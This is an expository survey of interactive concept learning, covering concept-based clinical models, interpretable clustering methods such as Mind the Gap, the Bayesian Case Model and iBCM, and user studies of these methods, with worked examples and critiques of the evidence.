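# Teaching human-understandable concepts to machine learning models interactively

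## What does it mean to teach a machine a concept?

Interactive concept learning is a family of methods for teaching a machine learning model a concept through repeated exchanges with a person. A machine learning model is a program that derives its behaviour from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. A concept here is a property that a person can name or recognise, such as "anxious patient" or "striped wing", and that an input has, lacks, or has to some degree. Some people teach concepts so that the model can use them to find or sort things. Others want the model's decisions stated in terms they already use.

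Developers cannot supply all these properties in advance. In *Overview-Based Example Selection in End-User Interactive Concept Learning*, Amershi, Fogarty and colleagues (2009) describe someone who searches the web for pictures of a "stereo" and wants only product photos. The keyword does not separate product photos from other pictures, and the developers of a search engine could not foresee every such distinction. The searcher usually cannot write the rule down either. Simard, Amershi and colleagues (2017) point out in *Machine Teaching* that people can recognize a recipe page without knowing what program their minds run to do it. If they knew, they could write the program themselves and would not need machine learning.

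Simard and colleagues define a concept as a mapping from any example to a label value. For instance, the concept "recipe page" is a function that returns 1 for a page with a cooking recipe and 0 for any other page. It may also return "undecided" for pages the person would rather decide on later. This definition is broader than the everyday one, because it also covers a function that returns 1 for every page with an odd number of letters. Teaching needs the narrower, everyday sense, because a person can hardly supply or check a mapping that means nothing to them.

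### From raw data to concepts to a prediction

A computer stores a hospital record as a long row of counts for hundreds of codes, such as the number of prescriptions for lorazepam (a sedative that doctors give for anxiety) or the number of diagnoses of generalised anxiety. A clinician who reads the record thinks "this patient has anxiety". In *Learning Interpretable Concept-Based Models with Human Feedback*, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2020) built a model that also converts the counts into concepts before it makes a prediction. It works in two steps, x → c → y. The concept detector g maps the input x to concept values c, and the prediction function f maps c to the predicted label y. In their hospital data, y was whether a patient with depression would receive an atypical antipsychotic within a year of a first antidepressant.

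Their g is very simple. Each concept has a list of codes, and the concept is present if the record contains at least one of them:

c_j = 1 if Σ_i A_ij x_i ≥ 1, and 0 otherwise,

where x_i is the count for code i, and A_ij is 1 if code i is on the list for concept j and 0 if it is not. Their f is a logistic regression, which adds up a weight for each concept that is present and squeezes the total into a probability: ŷ = σ(w·c + b), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

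Here is an example with invented numbers. The anxiety list holds lorazepam and generalised anxiety, and the insomnia list holds the code "other insomnia". The weights are 0.8 for anxiety and 0.4 for insomnia, and b is −1. A patient's record shows two lorazepam prescriptions and three entries for other insomnia, so both concepts are present. The total is 0.2, and the predicted probability of the prescription is 0.55. Without anxiety, the total would be −0.6 and the probability 0.35. A clinician can follow this calculation without looking at the codes. All the concepts that a person has supplied or accepted make up the concept set, which is called a vocabulary when it serves as the terms of an explanation or an instruction.

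The explanation is only as good as the match between the detector's "anxiety" and the clinician's. Lage and Doshi-Velez note that moving "other insomnia" onto the anxiety list might well improve the predictions, but the result would no longer be anxiety. We therefore need to measure both task accuracy, which is how often the final prediction is correct, and concept accuracy, which is how often the detector's concept values agree with reference labels. Lage and Doshi-Velez aim to maximise task accuracy subject to three constraints: f is interpretable, g is interpretable and g is intuitive. An engineer can satisfy the first two by choosing simple formulas. The third depends on what a particular user understands by a word, not on the data, so the engineer can only find out by asking the user.

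### Where the concepts come from

Sometimes a dataset already has labels for its concepts. For example, if someone has recorded the wing pattern in each of thousands of bird photographs, a model can learn to predict the pattern from the photograph. The concept bottleneck model of Koh and colleagues (2020) learns its concepts from such labels, so its users get concepts they did not choose. These labels are often missing. In medicine, someone would have to read through a patient's chart to produce one, which Lage and Doshi-Velez observe takes much longer than labelling an image.

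An algorithm can also find groupings by itself and leave a person to recognise and name them afterwards, as in the Mind the Gap Model of Kim, Shah and Doshi-Velez (2015). Pan and Zhang (2021), in *The Definitions of Interpretability and Learning of Interpretable Models*, applied this approach to neural networks that classify images. They trained a network one layer at a time. After each round, the user looked at what individual neurons (the network's small computing units) responded to on sample images and picked out those that corresponded to something meaningful, such as a colour or a horizontal line. The procedure froze the chosen neurons and retrained the others, with a penalty for resembling those already chosen, until a round produced nothing new that the user could recognise. Pan and Zhang then trained a separate concept detector for each accepted pattern and kept it in a pool for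 use on other datasets. Users of such a system can reject the patterns it finds but cannot request a particular concept, such as a dog's head, if no neuron comes to respond to it.

In elicitation, a person names a concept she already has and gives the system something to start from. The concepts will be familiar to her, but they may not be the ones that predict the label. Many systems combine elicitation with other approaches. For example, Lage and Doshi-Velez have the user name the concepts and an algorithm suggest what belongs to them.

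### The interactive cycle

In their system the exchange runs like this:

1. The clinician seeds the concept. She names "anxiety" and gives one code that belongs to it, generalised anxiety.
2. The system proposes an addition: does lorazepam belong to anxiety?
3. She accepts or rejects it.
4. The model updates. An accepted code goes onto the list, and the system refits f to the new concept values. A rejected code leaves the list as it was, but the system keeps the refusal and uses it to choose better proposals.
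5. She inspects the list and the predictions, and carries on, revises or stops.

This division of labour is sensible because a clinician can easily think of one or two codes for anxiety but has much more trouble recalling the many less common drugs and diagnoses that also belong to the concept.

Other systems use images or emails instead of codes, but the loop is much the same. Simard and colleagues compare its cycle of inspecting, editing, training and testing to debugging a program. The loop has to be quick. Lage and Doshi-Velez cite earlier work on topic models in which participants could not complete their task when updates took more than ten seconds. Their own system needed about two seconds per proposal on a set of restaurant reviews. In the conventional process that Simard and colleagues describe, one round typically takes weeks. A product group writes labelling guidelines, sends out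 perhaps 50,000 examples for labelling, finds that the guidelines were wrong and starts again.

A person's idea of a concept often changes during inspection, which Simard and colleagues call concept evolution. For example, someone teaching the concept "gardening" might label the web pages of botanical gardens as positive, then decide hours later that they do not count. She must then find and relabel them all, unless she had made "botanical gardens" a sub-concept, which she could move out of "gardening" with a single edit. *A Teaching Language for Building Object Detection Models* (Sultanum, Ghorashi and colleagues, 2020) describes this happening with a concept as simple as "person riding bicycle". One participant accepted a scooter with a seat as a bicycle, rejected the same scooter without a seat, and could not explain the difference.

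### Fixing a meaning and correcting a case

Suppose the patient in the invented example took lorazepam only once or twice, to calm her before an operation. Her clinician knows this and changes the value of "anxiety" on her record from 1 to 0. f then recomputes the probability, which falls from 0.55 to 0.35. Such a replacement is called an intervention. It uses the concept without changing its meaning, so the next patient with a lorazepam prescription will still count as anxious.

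The clinician could instead remove lorazepam from the list. That changes the meaning of "anxiety" for every record in the hospital, including those of patients who take the drug for anxiety and have no other code indicating it. People who write about "human feedback" on concepts easily confuse correcting a case with redefining a concept, and a system may well allow only one of them. A concept bottleneck model lets a user intervene on a case, but the labels in its training data have already determined what the concepts mean.

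### What a person can answer, and at what cost

The easiest way to teach a machine a concept is to tell it whether a feature is relevant, where a feature is one measurable piece of the input, such as a word or a code. In *Active Learning with Feedback on Features and Instances*, Raghavan, Madani and Jones (2006) timed eight people, six of them graduate students, as they judged whether single words and phrases were relevant to a topic and then sorted whole documents. Judging a feature took much less time on average than judging a document, and people identified over half of the most relevant features. Such feedback can work well when topics share much of their vocabulary. For example, news stories about hurricane Mitch and hurricane George both use "storm" and "damage", so a learner needs many documents to discover which words separate them. A person can point to "Mitch", which appears in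 42% of the stories about hurricane Mitch and in none about hurricane George. Feedback on features helps only when each feature has meaning on its own, as words and drug names do but pixels don't.

To label an example, a person only has to recognize the concept, but the model needs a number of labeled examples. Pixie, a prototype built by Sultanum and colleagues, required 16 images before it could make predictions about a new concept. Explaining the examples as well takes much longer. In a preliminary study with twelve people, participants got through two to five images in fifteen minutes when they judged each image and gave reasons.

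A description conveys more information than a label but takes more thought to write. Eight people who taught "person riding bicycle" to Pixie, a 2020 prototype, wrote an average of six short descriptions each, such as "person on top of bicycle" or "helmet, sometimes", in a 40-minute session in which they also labelled images. Several called the work surprisingly challenging. In the preliminary study, people could not put some notions into words, such as "natural" as against "man-made", or the look of water, and used pictures instead. These sessions give a fair idea of how much effort descriptions take, but not of how much they help a model learn, because Pixie's image recognisers learned only from the labels.

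A person can also teach a system by correcting its output. *Simultaneous Active Learning of Classifiers & Attributes via Relative Feedback* (Biswas and Parikh, 2013) gives the example of a system that mistakes a picture for a forest and a supervisor who replies, "No, this is too open to be a forest". The reason rules out "forest" for that picture and for every other picture at least as open. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) makes a similar point with an email sorter that displays the words behind each decision. A user who relabels a colleague's message about baseball as personal corrects that message, but she can control which words the sorter relies on only if it also lets her lower a word's weight. Such corrections are easy to make once the user has noticed the fault, which is the harder part.

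### Active learning and the choice of question

*Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2009) describes active learning, in which the system chooses its own training data by putting queries to an "oracle", such as a human annotator. The usual rule is uncertainty sampling, in which the system asks about the input it is least sure of, because that answer should teach it the most. For a yes-or-no concept, this is the input with a predicted probability closest to 0.5. *Closing the Loop* (Settles, 2011) presents DUALIST, a system that asks about single words as well as whole documents.

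Active learning reduces the number of labels a model needs, but some researchers argue that it makes poor use of the people who provide them. Amershi and colleagues object that it treats the user as an "information oracle", when people often have difficulty labelling things out of context. They also report that in an earlier study of image search, showing users the low-certainty examples that active learning favours had no effect. Simard and colleagues add that uncertainty sampling, which selects examples near the model's current decision boundary, can miss a whole cluster of positive examples that lie elsewhere. For example, a person building a recipe detector might search for "source of proteins" and find recipes for insects, which uncertainty sampling would probably never have turned up. For this reason, a number of systems let the user choose some or all of the examples.

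### Simulated users

Experiments with people are slow, so many researchers replace the person with a simulated user, a program that answers the system's questions from a stored list of correct answers. Raghavan and colleagues used an early form of this. They gave a program the labels of every document, had it rank all features by how much each reveals about the topic, and used this ranking in place of a human adviser's answers. They intended the result as an upper bound and then tested how close their eight participants could come to it. Lage and Doshi-Velez listed all the features for each concept by hand, with advice from a psychiatrist for the hospital data, and their simulated user accepted any proposal on the list. They could therefore repeat the experiment from 25 different sets of starting features, with ten proposals per concept each time, a workload few clinicians would have accepted.

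Unlike the participant with the two scooters, a simulated user has a fixed and complete concept from the start. It also never accepts a code just because it sounds right. Lage and Doshi-Velez acknowledge this limitation, writing that they "did not test it extensively with users". Such simulations are good evidence of how many questions an algorithm needs when the answers are correct. They don't show whether people would give those answers, and the one human figure available here, Raghavan and colleagues' "over half", is well short of what an oracle would achieve.

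### From image search to concept-based models

The idea that ordinary users could train concepts for their own purposes developed in image search. Fogarty, Tan and colleagues (2008) introduced *CueFlik*, which let people create their own rules for sorting search results by giving example images. Amershi and colleagues developed the idea further in 2009, calling it end-user interactive concept learning. In *Examining Multiple Potential Models in End-User Interactive Concept Learning*, Amershi, Fogarty and colleagues (2010) found that people naturally revised their work when they could examine several candidate models.

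Researchers working on text started from topic models, which sort the words of a document collection into groups that tend to occur together. Untrained users could only accept or reject these groups until *Interactive Topic Modeling* (Hu, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2014) introduced a way for them to tell the model which words belong together and which belong apart. A user's instructions can conflict with the data. *Why Didn't You Listen to Me?* (Kumar, Smith-Renner and colleagues, 2019) compared three such systems in simulation and found that the methods that followed instructions most closely did not produce the best topics.

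Simard and colleagues wanted a more general way for millions of people who know their subject, but not machine learning, to build models. Ramos, Meek and colleagues (2020) named this approach in *Interactive machine teaching*. It is an iterative process in which a person acts as a teacher and provides more than labels. The teacher may choose the examples, supply features, break a concept into simpler ones or state how concepts relate (tennis is a sport, and is not soccer). Some authors use "machine teaching" for the different, mathematical problem of finding the best training set for a given algorithm and target.

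Concept-based models such as Lage and Doshi-Velez's combined these strands by building a prediction function on top of concepts that a user helps to define. They remained a small part of the field for some time. In a 2022 overview that they do not claim is exhaustive, Teso and colleagues list two methods that learn a model from scratch through feedback on its explanations, and fifteen that debug an already trained model.

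## Can a machine propose groupings that people recognise and revise?

Someone who does not yet know what is in a dataset cannot easily name the concepts that matter in it. They can let an algorithm sort the data into clusters of similar items, then look for concepts in the result. Clustering programs usually describe a cluster by listing its most common features. Such a list gives an idea of what the cluster contains but not of how it differs from the others, since a feature such as salt may be common in every cluster of a recipe collection. *Mind the Gap* (Kim, Shah and Doshi-Velez, 2015) presents a model that searches for the features that distinguish clusters and reports them in a form people can read.

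### Formulas and gaps

The Mind the Gap Model works on data in which each feature is either present or absent. It groups features and joins those in each group with "and" or "or". For example, the group "hat or sunglasses" is present in any item that has a hat, sunglasses or both. Readers can understand such a formula at once, whereas the weighted sums that many older methods produce are much harder to interpret. Each feature can belong to only one group, which keeps the computation manageable.

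The model counts a group as important if it is common in some clusters and rare in all the others. Suppose the probability of "hat or sunglasses" is 0.90 in one cluster, 0.10 in a second and 0.05 in a third. The wide gap between 0.10 and 0.90 makes the group important. Another group might have probabilities of 0.90, 0.50 and 0.10. These also vary a lot, but the middle cluster fills the gap, so the group doesn't divide the clusters cleanly. Kim and colleagues chose this criterion because experts in several fields had told them that they often cared more about clear separation than about variation itself.

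The model is generative, meaning that it describes a random process that could have produced the data. The process has four steps:

1. Each feature joins a group g. Each group draws a formula, "and" or "or", and a marker y_g, which is 1 if the group is important and 0 if not.
2. For each group g and cluster k, the process draws β_gk, the probability that an item in that cluster has the group. If y_g = 0, β_gk comes from a distribution with a single peak. If y_g = 1, a coin flip first chooses between a distribution of low values and a distribution of high values, and β_gk comes from the chosen one. This two-peaked (bimodal) arrangement creates the gap.
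3. Each item joins one cluster k. For every group, the item then has the group with probability β_gk.
4. An item that lacks a group has none of its features. An item that has the group gets all of its features if the formula is "and", and at least one of them if the formula is "or".

Learning reverses this process. Given only each item's features, the algorithm searches for groups, formulas and clusters that would make those features probable. It starts with each feature in its own group, tries merging groups and keeps the mergers that improve the fit. Between mergers, it updates the clusters and the probabilities.

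### What the model found

Kim and colleagues illustrate the model with 400 cartoon faces, each with eight features: earmuffs, scarf, hat, sunglasses, pencil, silly glasses, face colour and mouth shape. The faces belong to three clusters. Winter faces usually have earmuffs and a scarf, student faces usually have a pencil and silly glasses, and vacation faces usually have sunglasses and a hat. Face colour is unrelated to the cluster.

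The Mind the Gap Model returned four groups. "Hat or sunglasses" marks the vacation faces, "earmuffs or scarf or smile" marks the winter faces, and silly glasses and pencils mark the students. It left out face colour. A program built only to sort the faces could have dropped either the hats or the sunglasses, since one of them is enough to recognise a vacation face. The model keeps both because it is meant to give an expert a full list of differences to look through.

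Most people would recognise "hat or sunglasses" as things to wear on holiday. The smile in the winter group is odder, because the description of winter faces doesn't include smiling. Someone who wanted the concept "dressed for the cold" would want to remove the smile, but the model doesn't let her.

The groups from real data are a similar mixture. In a set of 56 recipes with 147 ingredients, the model found three important groups. One contains several spices that occur in pasta, brownies and chili but not in punch. Another contains basic seasonings such as salt and pepper, which punch also lacks. The third contains oil, garlic, shallots and other savoury ingredients, which are common in pasta and chili but uncommon in punch and brownies. A cook might well call this third group "savoury". In a set of 101 animals, however, one group was "backbone or tail or toothless". This group may separate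 the clusters well, but probably nobody has a concept for it.

The medical data came from 184 patients with autism spectrum disorder, each with at least 200 recorded diagnoses. The model reduced 58 different diagnoses to nine important groups. Several groups resembled patterns that an earlier study of the condition had reported, such as epilepsy together with cerebral palsy, or a set of gastrointestinal disorders. This is encouraging because the model had no information about the earlier patterns.

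Kim and colleagues also measured how well the clusters matched classes that people had already assigned. They used mutual information, which is higher the better an item's cluster predicts its class. On 640 photographs of 20 people's faces (a different dataset from the cartoons), the model scored 0.59, the simple clustering method k-means scored 0.46, and the best of five other methods scored 0.627. On 11,000 images of handwritten digits, the model scored 0.53, k-means 0.45, and the other five methods between 0.176 and 0.364.

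The result for digits is probably weaker than it looks. Kim and colleagues took the scores of those five methods from an earlier publication and ran only k-means themselves. Even k-means beat all five by a wide margin, so some of the difference may come from how they prepared the images, which they converted to pure black and white. A high score also means only that the clusters match known classes, and people may still not understand them.

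No person steers this learning, which Kim and colleagues describe as "completely unsupervised". People only read and name the groups once they are formed. Kim and colleagues named the recipe clusters themselves, using the known recipe types. The paper mentions that an expert could in principle influence the groups by stating beforehand which features she expects to belong together, but it does not try this.

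### The reviewers' objection

One of the conference's published reviews of *Mind the Gap* raised this weakness. The paper's main claim was that its clusters were easier to interpret, and it supported the claim by presenting the groups and arguing that they were reasonable. The reviewer found the arguments sensible but insufficient, and said that a number of human subjects should judge the groups and that the paper should have compared them with other methods of describing the differences between clusters.

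The authors agreed that human experiments were a way to evaluate interpretability. They said they were collecting feedback from the experts who had provided the disease data and would add it to the final version. They responded to the objection about missing comparisons by pointing to the mutual information scores, which don't address it.

The published paper includes a pilot study with three domain experts. Kim and colleagues divided the autism data into three parts with about 20 diagnoses each. Each expert saw one part as a raw spreadsheet, one as k-means clusters and one as output from the Mind the Gap Model, and wrote a summary of two or three sentences for each. All three said that the raw data were impossible to summarise in five minutes and that the model's groups saved them from combining diagnoses by hand. One preferred the model outright. Another found it easier to build a narrative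 from the model but was also satisfied with k-means. The third liked the model's brevity but worried that "it may lose some information".

These comments suggest that the groups are useful to people who already know the subject, but they come from three people, and the study did not measure whether the summaries were more accurate. Most work on explainable AI has involved even less testing with people. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers on explainable AI, of which only 128, or 0.7%, had tested their explanations on people. The search relied on keywords in titles and abstracts, so it must have missed some studies, but Suh and colleagues note that even a tenfold undercount would raise the share to only 7%.

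### Prototypes and subspaces

People often explain a category by giving a typical example, such as a robin for "bird". Kim, Rudin and Shah (2015), in *The Bayesian Case Model*, built a clustering model on this habit. It describes each cluster by a prototype, a real data point that represents the cluster, and a subspace, the set of features that matter for belonging to it. In a cooking dataset, the model found a cluster of chili recipes whose prototype was "Generic Chili Recipe" and whose subspace was beer, chili powder and tomato. The prototype also contained garlic, onion and salt, but a recipe could differ in those and still belong to the cluster.

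The subspace is necessary because a good example can resemble a new case in only some ways. To find a good horror film, it helps to know someone who shares your taste in horror, even if you disagree about cartoons.

The model expresses this by giving each possible value v of a feature a weight:

g(v) = λ(1 + c·1[ω_sj = 1 and p_sj = v])

Here ω_sj is 1 if feature j is in the subspace of cluster s and 0 if it isn't, and p_sj is the prototype's value for that feature. The bracket equals 1 if both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. The constants λ and c determine how closely the members of a cluster match the prototype. An illustration with 240 drawings of smiley faces used λ = 1 and c = 50. Suppose that the faces come in three colours (an invented number) and that the prototype is green. If colour is in the subspace, green has a weight of 51 and the other two colours each have a weight of 1, so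 on average 96% of the cluster will be green. If colour is not in the subspace, all three colours have a weight of 1 and are equally likely on average.

An item can also take its features from more than one cluster. For example, a viewer's horror films may match those of one typical moviegoer, and her action films those of another. The algorithm begins with a random guess at the clusters. It then uses Gibbs sampling, which repeatedly redraws the cluster assignments, prototypes and subspaces, each time holding everything else at its current value. Different random starts can lead to different clusters.

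Kim, Rudin and Shah tested the prototypes on 24 people. Each participant saw the ingredients, but not the names, of 16 new dishes and assigned each dish to one of four to six clusters. Half of the questions described each cluster by the ingredients of a prototype, and the other half used an equally long list of the top ingredients according to latent Dirichlet allocation, a standard topic model. Participants chose the right cluster 85.9% of the time with prototypes and 71.3% of the time with top ingredients. They took about 32 seconds per question in both conditions.

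This is much better evidence than the pilot study of the Mind the Gap Model, because it measures whether people understood the clusters well enough to use them. The researchers also reran the topic model until its clusters were recognisable, so they were not comparing prototypes with an obviously bad alternative. However, they showed the prototypes without their subspaces, so the experiment supports showing people a real example but doesn't test whether marking the important features helps.

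Participants reported no significant preference for either kind of description, even though they did much better with one of them. Evidently people can't always tell which explanation helped them, which is a reason to be careful with studies that only ask for opinions.

The later *Bayesian Patchworks* (2018) criticises another part of the Bayesian Case Model's output, the mixture weights, which summarise each item by the share that each cluster contributes. It argues that nobody can interpret these weights directly, because the prototypes behind them are not fixed. The paper presents a rival case-based model for predicting health outcomes, which generally predicted better than the Bayesian Case Model in the paper's own comparison.

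### Letting the user change the clusters

Neither of the models described so far lets users object to a grouping. *iBCM* (Kim, Glassman and colleagues, 2015) explains why they might want to. Suppose a retailer wants to group its customers to assign sales staff to them. Grouping them by the products they buy and grouping them by region may fit the data equally well, but the retailer's teams are already organised by region. The algorithm has no access to this information, so someone has to provide it.

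The interactive Bayesian Case Model (iBCM) lets users revise its clusters by changing their prototypes and subspaces. A user can choose a different item as a cluster's prototype, or mark a feature as important or unimportant. To do this, she needs to understand the data but not the statistics. She also has more influence than users of Pan and Zhang's image classifier, who could only pick from the patterns their network produced. For instance, a patent expert can build a cluster around a milestone patent she knows well.

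After each change to a feature or a prototype, the program asks whether she is "somewhat confident" or "very confident". Kim (2015), in *Interactive and Interpretable Machine Learning Models for Human Machine Collaboration*, a doctoral thesis, describes what happens next. If the user is somewhat confident that a feature f is important for a cluster s, the program raises q_sf, the probability it gives to this being true before it looks at the data:

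q_sf = min(1, H·q0)

Kim set q0, the usual starting probability, to 0.8. H is a constant greater than 1. If H were 1.2, for example, q_sf would rise from 0.8 to 0.96.

This change can have a large effect. A probability of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1 that the feature is important, and 0.96 means odds of 24 to 1. Suppose the data favour the opposite conclusion by 10 to 1 (again an invented number). The probability that the feature is important then falls to 0.29 without her feedback (odds of 4 to 10) and to 0.71 with it (odds of 24 to 10). If the data were against her by 100 to 1, the probability would be only 0.19 even with her feedback, so her opinion can decide a close case but not overturn strong evidence.

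If she is very confident, the program skips this calculation and sets ω_sf to the value she has chosen, regardless of the data. It then works out only which items belong to which cluster. With the feedback from the example, a feature she has marked as important has a probability of 1 instead of 0.71 or 0.19.

The difference between "somewhat confident" and "very confident" depends on H. If H is 1.25 or more, H·q0 reaches 1 and so does q_sf. The two settings then have the same effect on the feature, and no amount of data can lower the probability. The formula can only raise the probability that a feature is important, although the interface also lets users mark a feature as unimportant.

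Before iBCM recalculates the clusters, it sets starting assignments that reflect the user's feedback. If the user has marked "yellow" as important for a cluster whose prototype is a yellow triangle, the program provisionally assigns the colour of every yellow item to that cluster and makes all other assignments at random. Gibbs sampling then continues from these assignments. Without this step, the algorithm might settle on another grouping that fits the data about as well but ignores the user's feedback.

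The program also shows a message when a user's feedback conflicts with the data. If she marks a feature as unimportant with low confidence but the data suggest that it matters, the message invites her to repeat the instruction with high confidence if she feels strongly. Kim warns that careless feedback given with high confidence can spoil the clusters. For example, a user might insist on grouping films by length when no sensible grouping by length exists. The program can then only explain why the result is not what she expected.

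These changes redefine a cluster, so they affect every item in it, unlike an intervention on a single case. But they apply only to the current clustering, and the user can't add a missing cluster. Kim lists both as future work.

### Two studies of iBCM

In the first study, 24 participants sorted simple drawings that differed in shape, pattern and, in half of the conditions, colour. The eight conditions had two to five clusters, and in half of them some kinds of drawing were more common than others. Each participant first stated how they wanted to group the drawings, for example by shape, and rated from 1 to 5 how well a grouping from the ordinary Bayesian Case Model matched that aim. They then used iBCM to change the grouping until they were satisfied, which took up to 31 rounds, and rated the result. The second rating was significantly higher in all eight conditions.

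This result is unsurprising, because Kim built the data so that several groupings were equally good. The ordinary model had to pick one without knowing which the participant wanted, whereas iBCM let the participant tell it. Any method that asks the user would have an advantage here, even a menu with the options "shape", "pattern" and "colour". The study shows that people can get the grouping they want by adjusting prototypes and features, but not that this is better than other methods or that it would work when the user's wishes conflict with the data.

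Kim used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares each person's two ratings, and reports z values of about 6.1 for every condition. But with 24 pairs of ratings, this test cannot produce a z value above about 4.9, even if every participant gives a higher rating the second time. Kim may have used a different test or counted the ratings differently. The thesis also does not report the average ratings, so readers can't tell how large the improvement was.

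In the second study, which was closer to real work, twelve people who had taught introductory programming in Python explored 554 student programs to prepare a review session. Another tool, OverCode, first gave the same name to variables that behave alike. The features were the words in the code, such as "while" or "assert". Teachers could click on a word to mark it as important for a cluster, or make a student's program the cluster's prototype.

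For each homework problem, the teachers had ten minutes to list all the approaches students had taken. They used iBCM for some problems and an alternative tool for others. The alternative displayed clusters from the ordinary model and had a button that replaced them with a new set, prepared from another random start. This comparison is fairer than the one in the first study because both tools gave the teachers something to do and showed them more than one grouping.

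Teachers preferred iBCM, and twelve of the fifteen survey questions had statistically significant results. They felt it helped them more in exploring the full range of submissions, and they found it useful to be able to change the prototypes and the important features. But their answers showed no significant difference in how many different types of submissions they had seen (p = 0.35) or how productive they felt (p = 0.09).

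The teachers' task was to find the different approaches, so their lists would have been the best evidence, but Kim does not report how many approaches they found with each tool. The study therefore shows that teachers liked having control, but not that they learned more about their students' work. The recipe experiment is a good reason not to infer the second from the first. One teacher wrote that with the alternative "I had fewer insights (but I was more sure of them)".

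In an earlier pilot, Kim, Glassman and colleagues asked three teachers to write grading rubrics and comments for students. The teachers liked being able to start from a few prototypes and to check how common a keyword was. But a single program in the wrong cluster was enough to confuse them. They also wanted to work with the structure of the code instead of keywords, which iBCM did not allow because users can only choose from its existing features. The researchers suggested presenting iBCM as a tool for discovery rather than organisation, and the instructions in the later study stressed that teachers were not to group or grade the programs.

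### Splitting a confused grouping

Sometimes a machine's grouping mixes two concepts. *Personalized Interpretability* (Michalski, Wróbel and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that lets users separate them. It works with image classifiers that base their decisions on recurring visual patterns. The classifier explains each pattern by showing the parts of images that match it best. Ideally these would all show one concept, such as the heads of birds, but some patterns mix heads with wings.

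In their system, YoursProtoP, the user labels each of these image parts as "Concept A", "Concept B" or "Something Else". The program then copies the pattern's detector. It trains the original on the examples of A and the copy on the examples of B, and leaves the detectors for all other patterns unchanged.

Michalski and colleagues tested this on 54 people, 18 each for photographs of birds, cars and pets. A program picked out the ten patterns in each dataset that seemed most mixed. Participants agreed that between 70.6% (pets) and 91.7% (birds) of these patterns were inconsistent. After the split, they rated between 80.4% and 88.3% of the patterns as more consistent than before. The work took six to ten minutes on average. As in the iBCM studies, participants judged the results of their own choices, and nobody rated a random split for comparison.

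Task accuracy on the bird photographs stayed at 84.3% when the program split ten patterns without a user. But on a set of artificial birds, accuracy fell as the number of splits increased.

People did not always agree on what the two concepts were. Their labels matched 89% of the time for birds and 87% for cars, but only 50% for pets. Michalski and colleagues suspect that the pet patterns contained more than two concepts, so people who had to choose between A and B had to decide how to divide them. A split that makes sense to one user may therefore be useless to another.

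More recent systems give users further ways to influence a grouping, but the evidence for them lags behind. *IPBC* (2026) lets a user adjust clusters on a visual map of the data and see how the map changes after each correction. Its evaluation used a simulated user, leaving a study with people for future work. In *Perspectives* (2026), the user first states which aspect of a document collection interests her, and a language model rewrites the documents accordingly before an algorithm clusters them. She can then revise the clusters, and the system can use the assignments she accepts to bring its representation of the documents closer to what she had in mind.

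## Can a person define a concept by choosing its features?

Lage and Doshi-Velez let a user begin with a concept she already has and decide, code by code, what belongs to it, whereas the user of a clustering program has to wait for the algorithm to produce a group worth correcting. Her decisions fill in the table A from the formula for g. The table has one cell for each pair of a code and a concept, so with the 989 codes in their hospital data, four concepts need 3,956 cells. Few clinicians would answer that many questions. The method asks 40, ten for each concept, and most of its work is choosing which ones to ask.

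Researchers who study hospital records often define a condition by counting the relevant codes and setting a threshold. Lage and Doshi-Velez set the threshold at one, so a single code is enough. A clinician can therefore read the list of codes for "anxiety" and see everything that could make the model label a patient anxious.

The simple rule also limits what she can express. She can't require two codes to appear together, and she can't exclude patients who took a drug for some other reason, such as the one who had lorazepam before an operation.

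### Choosing the next question

The clinician first gives each concept one code. The program then makes all ten proposals for one concept before moving on to the next, so she doesn't have to switch back and forth. A useful proposal must improve the predictions and be one she will accept, so the program computes two scores for every code she has not yet judged.

The first score is the task accuracy with the code on the list. The program adds the code provisionally, leaves the weights of f unchanged to save time, and counts how many labels the model predicts correctly.

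The second score estimates how likely she is to accept the code. It assumes that she will treat similar codes alike, where two codes are similar if they tend to occur in the same patients' records. The measure is the Jaccard similarity J, which runs from 0 for codes that never occur together to 1 for codes with identical records. The formula comes from Zhu, Ghahramani and Lafferty (2003), in *Semi-Supervised Learning Using Gaussian Fields and Harmonic Functions*, who wanted to label a large set of items, such as scanned digits, when only a few had labels. They give every possible labelling an energy:

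E = ½ Σ w_ij (f_i − f_j)²

Here w_ij is the similarity of items i and j, and f_i and f_j are their labels. The energy E rises whenever two similar items get different labels. The probability of a labelling is proportional to e^(−βE), where β is a positive constant, so labellings that give similar items the same label are the most probable.

Lage and Doshi-Velez apply this to the clinician's answers. Let a be her answer about code i, with 1 for acceptance and 0 for refusal, and let a_m be the answer she has already given about code m. With β = 1:

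P(a) ∝ exp(−½ Σ_m J(i, m)(a − a_m)²)

Their paper omits the minus sign from the formula, which would give the highest scores to codes that resemble the ones she has refused. This is almost certainly a misprint, because Zhu and colleagues include the minus sign, and so does *Human-in-the-Loop Learning of Interpretable and Intuitive Representations*, an earlier version that Lage and Doshi-Velez (2020) presented at a workshop.

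Comparing the two possible answers, and leaving aside the codes she has not yet judged, gives a simpler formula:

P(accept) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(S − R)/2))

S is the code's total similarity to the codes she has accepted for the concept, and R is its total similarity to those she has rejected.

Here is one round with invented numbers. The clinician has seeded "anxiety" with generalised anxiety and "insomnia" with other insomnia. She has also accepted clonazepam, a sedative, for "anxiety". The program counts each concept's seed as refused for the other concepts, so "anxiety" has two accepted codes and one refused code. Task accuracy is 0.600, and four codes remain.

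| Code | Task accuracy if added | S | R | P(accept) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trazodone | 0.612 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.45 |
| Lorazepam | 0.608 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.60 |
| Group psychotherapy | 0.604 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.52 |
| Anxiety, unspecified | 0.601 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.62 |

The program first keeps the k codes with the highest task accuracy. If k is 3, this rules out "anxiety, unspecified". It then proposes the remaining code she is most likely to accept, which is lorazepam. If she rejected it, the program would lower the scores of similar codes, such as the related drug alprazolam.

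If the program had considered only accuracy, it would have proposed trazodone, an antidepressant that doctors also prescribe for sleep, and she would probably have refused it. It would have proposed "anxiety, unspecified" if it had considered only the probability of acceptance; she would have accepted that feature, but it would have barely improved the predictions. With the sign reversed, the program would have proposed trazodone again. In the real experiments, k was 5% of all features, or about 49 hospital codes.

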